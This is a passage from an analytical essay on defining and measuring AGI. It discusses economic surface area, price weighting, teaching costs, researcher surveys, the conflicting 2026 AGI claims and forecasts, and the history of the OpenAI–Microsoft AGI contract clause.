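If C rises to 2.8, which is 180% more coding, and R stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The modest increase in releases is therefore about what we should expect if AI greatly speeds up one stage and doesn't speed up the others. Speeding up coding further would hardly help, but a tool that doubled the amount of reviewing would help a lot.

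Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that bottleneck in company records. They used 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare adopters with firms that hadn't yet adopted. After firms introduced agents, code became easier to produce, but reviewers had more work. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

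Neither study was an experiment, and developers may take up a new tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate its estimated effect on coding. Comparing them with similar developers removes some of this bias. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output because their value ranges from fixing a spelling mistake to saving a hospital millions, and app store counts miss software that firms write for their own staff.

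Even for tasks that AI does from beginning to end, economic surface area is a poor guide to the effect on output, because it depends only on whether AI is cheaper, not on how much cheaper. Suppose AI is cheaper for tasks that make up 10% of all costs. If it does every $50 of that work for $49, the economy saves 0.2% of its costs. If it does the same work for $22, the economy saves 5.6%. Economic surface area is 10% in both cases. A useful report would also include the savings.

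### Which year's prices to use

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work," and ParrotRobot (2025) points out in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* that this could mean very different things. More than half of England's workers were once in agriculture. Machines now do nearly all of that work, but it would be odd to say that farm machines do most of the valuable work in today's economy. When machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and a larger share of total spending goes to work that machines can't do.

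The effect can be large. Suppose an economy spends $60 billion on office work and $40 billion on care of the sick and elderly. AI learns to do all the office work at a twentieth of the cost, and people buy twice as much of it, for $6 billion. They spend the other $94 billion on care. Valued at the old prices, AI can do 60% of the economy's work. Valued at the new prices, it can do only 6%, because AI has made office work so much cheaper.

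ParrotRobot prefers to measure after the economy has adjusted. A reader replied with a story about someone in 1800 who asks how much of the modern economy consists of mechanized farming, hears a tiny number, and concludes that the machines won't matter. By the reader's reasoning, we should use prices from before the change. ParrotRobot answered that, with those prices, society could meet the definition of AGI gradually, through fifty years of ordinary software, without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

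That is a fair objection to using old prices to decide when AGI has arrived. It is much weaker against a measure that doesn't use the word "general" and isn't meant to identify a moment of arrival. Old prices seem better for measuring how much AI has changed, and new prices for finding out what people will still have to do.

Old prices go out of date because new kinds of work appear. Price statisticians handle new products by updating the weights every year or so and linking the results. Researchers could do the same here by measuring each year how much of the previous year's human work AI has become able to do. If that share were 10% every year for a decade, it would add up to 65% of a changing economy (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if everyone was still employed at the end. Import AI (2026) discusses the Remote Labor Index in similar terms, comparing the growth of AI's abilities with growth in the work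 where people have a comparative advantage, meaning work for which they give up less other output than AI would. People could keep finding such work for a long time, or AI could learn the new tasks as quickly as they appear.

### When one step is missing

If a job consists of 20 tasks that each account for an equal share of the wages, and AI can do 19 of them, AI's surface area in that job is 95%. But the last task may be signing off the accounts, and whoever signs has to understand them. If she needs most of a week to reconstruct what the AI did, the employer has saved very little.

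In the discussion of Millidge's essay, another reader similarly argued that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. Somebody also has to notice when two parts don't fit together or the client has changed her mind. The reader expected that by 2030 AI would complete half of tasks that take people one to three years, but doubted that this would be enough to replace managers.

Researchers can deal with part of this by measuring larger units. The Remote Labor Index already does so by judging whole projects, since a client can't use a video that is finished except for the sound. A job-level measure would count a job's wages only if AI could do the whole job. The true effect probably lies between the task-level and job-level figures, because employers can reorganise the work and give the remaining steps to fewer people. The job-level figure could also rise suddenly. If AI lacks only one skill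 needed for a thousand jobs, such as reliable use of ordinary office software, a single improvement could bring all of them within reach in the same year.

### Abilities that wages don't capture

Wages are a poor guide to importance. Only a few thousand people in the United States work as mathematicians, and they earn less than 0.01% of all wages. Replacing all of them, or proving the Riemann hypothesis, would barely increase an AI's economic surface area. People earn nothing for looking after their own children or parents, so if a robot could do this work, the measure would count only the part that people now pay others to do.

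Surface area can also miss dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The wages of security staff would count toward surface area, but they have little to do with the damage a criminal could cause with the same skill, and there is no published wage for making a biological weapon. Judging the risk of such misuse requires direct tests of these abilities. Surface area would mislead governments that used it to measure risk, since an AI with a surface area of 2% could be much more dangerous than one with 40%.

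Slow adoption is a weaker objection, since surface area is supposed to measure what AI could do. But if a gap between ability and use lasts for years, that is a reason to doubt the estimated ability. Employers may be slow, or they may face costs that the researchers left out, such as connecting the AI to old databases or insuring against its mistakes. MYCIN, for example, might never have counted if its total cost had included the time doctors spent typing in their answers.

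### A system that could be taught any job

A system that could learn any office job in a month, but couldn't do any of them when it was released, would have an economic surface area of zero on that day. A collection of expert systems that can't learn but covers a fifth of the economy would score far higher, although most employers would be more excited about the system that can learn. A clever school-leaver would also score low, because she can do very little paid work before somebody trains her.

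So the measure as defined does underrate learners, for the same reason that task coverage does. The remedy is to include the cost of teaching, spread over the number of times the system will do the task:

c + v + T / N < p · h

Here T is the cost of teaching the task once, and N is the number of times the system then does it. In the $50 example with the easy check, AI saves $28 each time. A laboratory that needs 1,000 slides of an unusual kind examined would save $28,000, so it isn't worth building a training pipeline that costs $500,000. If a technician could teach the system in an afternoon for $200, it would be worth teaching it this task and hundreds of other small ones. Patel thinks such tasks make up much of a job, and if a system is expensive to teach, it won't be worth using for them, however capable it is at common tasks.

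Researchers could then report economic surface area for several amounts of teaching, such as none, a day and a month. System A, which could do 90 of 100 tasks but never learned, would score 90 each time. System B would start at 40 and rise with teaching. An employer who needs help immediately would look at the scores with little or no teaching, while an investor with a five-year plan would look at the scores after more of it.

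The reader who described the training pipeline wanted to know how much it would cost to train models for every major job the way they have been trained for mathematics and coding, and how quickly that cost would fall as AI automated the pipeline. The reader also thought that training models on enough different tasks might make each new one cheaper to learn, until a few examples were enough. If that happened, T would fall towards the cost of training a new employee, and it would become hard to tell a growing set of expert systems from a general learner by comparing training costs.

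## How experts, companies and contracts use the term

People still use the term AGI alongside measures like economic surface area. Companies announce that AGI has arrived, forecasters predict when it will, and for almost seven years a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on it. If the term works as a shared benchmark, two people who know the same facts about a system should usually agree on whether it is AGI. Surveys, public statements and contracts give some idea of how often they do.

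### What researchers mean by intelligence

Survey designers have mostly asked researchers about intelligence and hardly ever about AGI. Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reported early results from a survey in which 567 respondents rated published definitions. For Pei Wang's definition, which in its full form requires an intelligent system to learn from experience, 58.6% chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Respondents could agree with several definitions, so we can't conclude that most of them preferred Wang's.

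We also can't conclude much about AI researchers in general. Colin Lewis's open call, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, invited a wide range of professionals and asked readers to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. People could answer anonymously, and those who responded were presumably the ones who cared about definitions.

Even among these volunteers, there was little consensus. Wang's definition won agreement from 58.6% of them, so two picked at random would both agree with it or both not agree about 51% of the time (0.586² + 0.414²), compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin.

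Researchers agree more about which criteria are relevant to intelligence. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. From a list of criteria, 86% chose generalisation as relevant, 83% adaptability, 83% reasoning and 79% the acquisition of knowledge and skills. Their choices differed little by field or occupation. Only 29% considered the language models of the time intelligent, and 54% thought the models lacked generalisation.

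By the same arithmetic, two random respondents would agree about 76% of the time on whether generalisation matters, 59% of the time on whether language models are intelligent, and 50% of the time on whether the models lack generalisation. The researchers largely shared a vocabulary but disagreed about how to apply it. The survey described generalisation as "successfully handling new types of data and situations", and people can accept that wording and still disagree about how new a situation has to be. Some of the 46% who didn't say the models lack generalisation may also have been unsure.

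About 56% of students called the models intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. Respondents whose goal was to build intelligent systems were also more likely than others to call the models intelligent. When respondents chose which entities were intelligent from a list of animals and machines, the models ranked between ants and amoebas. Most respondents were academics who had seen the survey on social media or a mailing list, and their answers are about models from nearly two years ago.

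Højer and colleagues didn't ask what AGI means, and they note that surveys about when AGI will arrive don't focus on definitions either. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference and about 10% of the public seemed to know what the letters stand for.

Policymakers may also use words differently from researchers. Krafft, Young and colleagues compared a survey of AI researchers with published policy documents in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. The researchers preferred to define AI by what systems technically do, while the documents more often compared machines with human thought and behaviour. The study covered AI in general, but a law about AGI could easily define the term differently from researchers too.

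A larger, better survey would show how people use the term "AGI", which matters for a shared benchmark, but not which definition is best. At one time most people would have called a whale a fish, and a poll wouldn't have revealed biologists' good reasons for classifying it as a mammal. If 95% of researchers defined AGI by learning, they would understand one another better, but they could still be wrong to think that learning is the ability that matters for jobs or safety.

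### Claims and denials from the same months

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI". Fridman had suggested an unusual test for AGI, in which an AI would have to start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Huang thought AI could already do that, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't asked for the company to last. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

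A few days before the podcast came out, Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, published the cognitive taxonomy mentioned earlier. They suggested that an AGI must at least match the median adult in each of ten mental faculties, and that current models were far behind in some, such as learning from experience. Huang could accept all of their evidence without changing his answer, because a model might launch a popular app even if it couldn't remember customers' complaints from the day before.

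Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then the current models, against four prominent definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's and DeepMind's. He thought they met none of them. His evidence included their trouble with jobs that take more than a couple of days, with simple websites, and with Pokémon games that children can finish. Some of this evidence soon went out of date, because newer models could finish a Pokémon game and some programming jobs that take people days. His complaint that models don't learn from experience over long periods has held up better.

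OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which isn't the definition in the company's charter. A system could be smarter than people in conversation and still be worse at most paid work. Brockman is vaguer about the date in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, where he expects people to look back and say that AGI arrived "about this time", and perhaps that it arrived with "about this model".

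Five days later, Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, reported Huang's second declaration of the year. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. That is a reason to check it, but we can only do so if we know what he meant.

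Other people reached different verdicts that month. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed three of them:

- Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.
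- Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. By that standard, a system that has to read the whole internet isn't one.
- Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

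Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, answered Huang with a test he had designed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Its ten tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality. Very few people could do eight of them, so passing requires much more than intelligence as broad as a person's.

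| When (2026) | Who | Has AGI arrived? | Definition or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Huang | Yes | An AI can build a company worth $1 billion |
| March | DeepMind researchers | No | At least the median adult's level in ten faculties |
| September | Brockman | Yes | Generally smarter than humans, with the verdict left to readers |
| September | Huang | Yes | None given |
| September | Agüera y Arcas | Yes, years ago | An open-ended range of tasks |
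| September | Bach | No | Better learning and reasoning from much less data |
| September | Goertzel | No | Includes creativity |
| September | Marcus | No | Eight of ten difficult tasks |

Most of these people could agree about what Astra does and still give the answers in the table. Agüera y Arcas doesn't need Astra to be creative, and Bach wouldn't be satisfied with a creative Astra that still needed so much data. A few disputes are about facts. Other people could test Goertzel's view of Astra's creativity, for example by having specialists compare its ideas with researchers' ideas without knowing the source of each.

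The AGI Society, which organises the yearly AGI conference, tried to check the September claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The report notes that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore assesses Astra against a long list of proposed tests, many of which nobody had run on the model. It also warns against giving Astra credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, because a more powerful internal model produced it and Astra only helped to verify it, a distinction that matters if an AGI has to be a single system.

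### Forecasts with different finishing lines

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and some of this difference comes from the definitions. The forecasts below are all from 2026.

| Who | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg (November) | "Minimal AGI" | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis (October) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project (November) | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
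| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April and May) | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, assuming it comes this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (April and May) | The same | Median 2047, with the same assumption |

Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Kahn reports that Legg has described his minimum standard as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Hassabis, his co-founder at DeepMind, has a much higher standard. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reports that Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

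The 1911 test is a good way to distinguish discovery from recall, provided that the training data includes nothing written later. But it is a very strict test of human-level intelligence, since passing it means doing what Einstein did. That fits Hassabis's standard, which is that AI should be capable of everything people are capable of, but Legg has in mind what people typically do.

Legg and Hassabis might therefore have the same expectations but give different dates for AGI. If both thought that AI would probably reach ordinary human ability by the end of 2027 and Einstein's a year or so later, Legg would give the earlier date and Hassabis the later one, only because they define the term differently.

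The other forecasts conflict in a way that definitions can't explain, because the forecasters expect different futures. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat 90th-percentile professionals in nearly every office job, so the easier milestone must be at least as likely as the harder one by any given date. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives the harder milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028, so it should give the easier one at least about the same chance. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the easier milestone a 50% chance by 2050.

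The panel's milestone requires success in "every" such occupation, so one difficult profession could delay it for years, whereas "virtually all" allows exceptions. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts considerably earlier, mainly because the group estimated that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Some of the panel may also have changed their minds since May.

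Wording can also affect answers when people don't have settled views. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It is hard to believe that combining the tasks would take another 69 years, even if a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, as the critics of task-based measures argued. The respondents probably hadn't worked out how the two milestones were related.

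Two people can find out whether they disagree about words by betting on something both could observe. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks began as such a bet, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They should be able to agree on who won, whether or not the tasks are a good definition of AGI.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition they could enforce. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", so its commercial rights would stop at AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from that point. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which described AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Kahn adds that OpenAI's nonprofit board reportedly had the power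 to decide when AGI had been achieved. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by applying a vague definition.

The companies signed a new agreement in 2023 but didn't publish it. In December 2024, the technology site The Information reported that the agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Summaries of the report differ on whether profits were the only test. They were in the summary that Willison quotes, but according to The Decoder, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The difference could have mattered, because a system that only designed enormously profitable drugs might meet the first definition but not the second.

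A profit test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but its result depends on the market as well as the system's abilities. If a competitor gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's system would be just as intelligent but much less profitable, and it might no longer count as AGI. Microsoft's own researchers have used the term differently. In March 2023, a team of them described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI, although it had earned far less than $100 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the same model "still flawed, still limited".

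In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give them a definition. Less now depended on their verdict, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged.

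Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, as does The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. In September Brockman confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

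So two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a broad description, a profit target and a panel, and then settled on dates. That is fairly good evidence that AGI was a poor trigger for a contract, but it isn't conclusive, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for example, wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers. Contracts also often contain vague terms such as "reasonable efforts". Courts can apply those terms, partly because they can look at earlier rulings, but nobody had ruled on whether a system was AGI.

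This history also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's public statements. If Brockman had said "I think we're there" in September 2025, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider what it meant for the contract. By September 2026 he could say it without any effect on the contract, and it was good publicity for a new product. The companies' agreed definition of AGI shows how they were willing to divide their money and risk, but it isn't evidence that AGI consists of $100 billion in profit.

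### Whether to keep the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks it is time to stop talking about AGI. Toner describes the concept as a fuzzy cloud of related points. When AI could only detect spam or read postcodes, all the points lay in roughly the same direction, so it didn't matter which one a speaker meant. The best systems are now inside the cloud and meet some definitions of AGI but not others, so the term is no help unless the speaker says which definition they mean.

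Her argument depends on AI's progress having been uneven, or jagged. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. She thinks the term had stopped being useful by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

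Toner suggests different replacements for "AGI" depending on what the speaker means. She says people who expect a sudden change should name the development they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. People who only mean that AI still has a long way to go can say "far more capable than today's", or "superintelligence", which she considers just as fuzzy but still far enough away. She also likes concrete images, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

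Some of these would need further work before they could serve as benchmarks. Using "as adaptable as humans" would reopen the argument about how to measure learning. Todd makes automated research more precise by asking whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using its AI than if it fired all its human researchers. Companies might be able to answer that with short trials. One of Toner's readers thought that people were already defining "superintelligence" however it suited them, as they had with AGI.

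Todd would also prefer more precise terms, but he defends human level as a sensible threshold. In his view, an AI that does a narrower range of things than people remains a tool, whereas one that could do almost everything would be more like a huge number of extra workers, or even a new species. He worries that people who hear that AGI is already here will see that life is fairly normal and decide that AGI was never a big deal. This is a good reason to care about a high threshold, but it doesn't help us recognise when AI has reached it. If AI automates research years before it can manage a building site, the change Todd has in mind could begin before AI reaches human level at almost everything.

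A vague term can also describe a real aim. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of their first business plan. They couldn't have given investors an exact test for it, but investors could tell that they wanted to build more than software for a single task, such as filtering spam. The researchers around Goertzel had already used the phrase in the same way. Medical charities similarly try to cure cancer without deciding in advance which cancers, or how many years of survival, would count.

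The aim also affects what a company does. A firm that makes software for reading X-rays can stop when the software reads them well. A company that wants one system to do nearly all mental work will train it on everything it can find, spend far more on computing, and need to plan for what happens if it succeeds. Saying that the second company is trying to build AGI makes this difference clear, while calling both "AI companies" hides it. The term is less useful for telling the biggest developers apart, because several now share that goal. Siegler has a point when he calls AGI a marketing term, but a company can use it for marketing and also mean it.

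This defence works for sentences about what a company is trying to do. It doesn't work for "we have built AGI" or "AGI will arrive by 2028", because the listener needs to know what counts as AGI. Legg partly solves this by putting "Minimal" in front of the term and explaining what he means. Brockman left readers to decide what counts, so people who disagreed with him in September couldn't tell whether they disagreed about Astra or about the meaning of the term.
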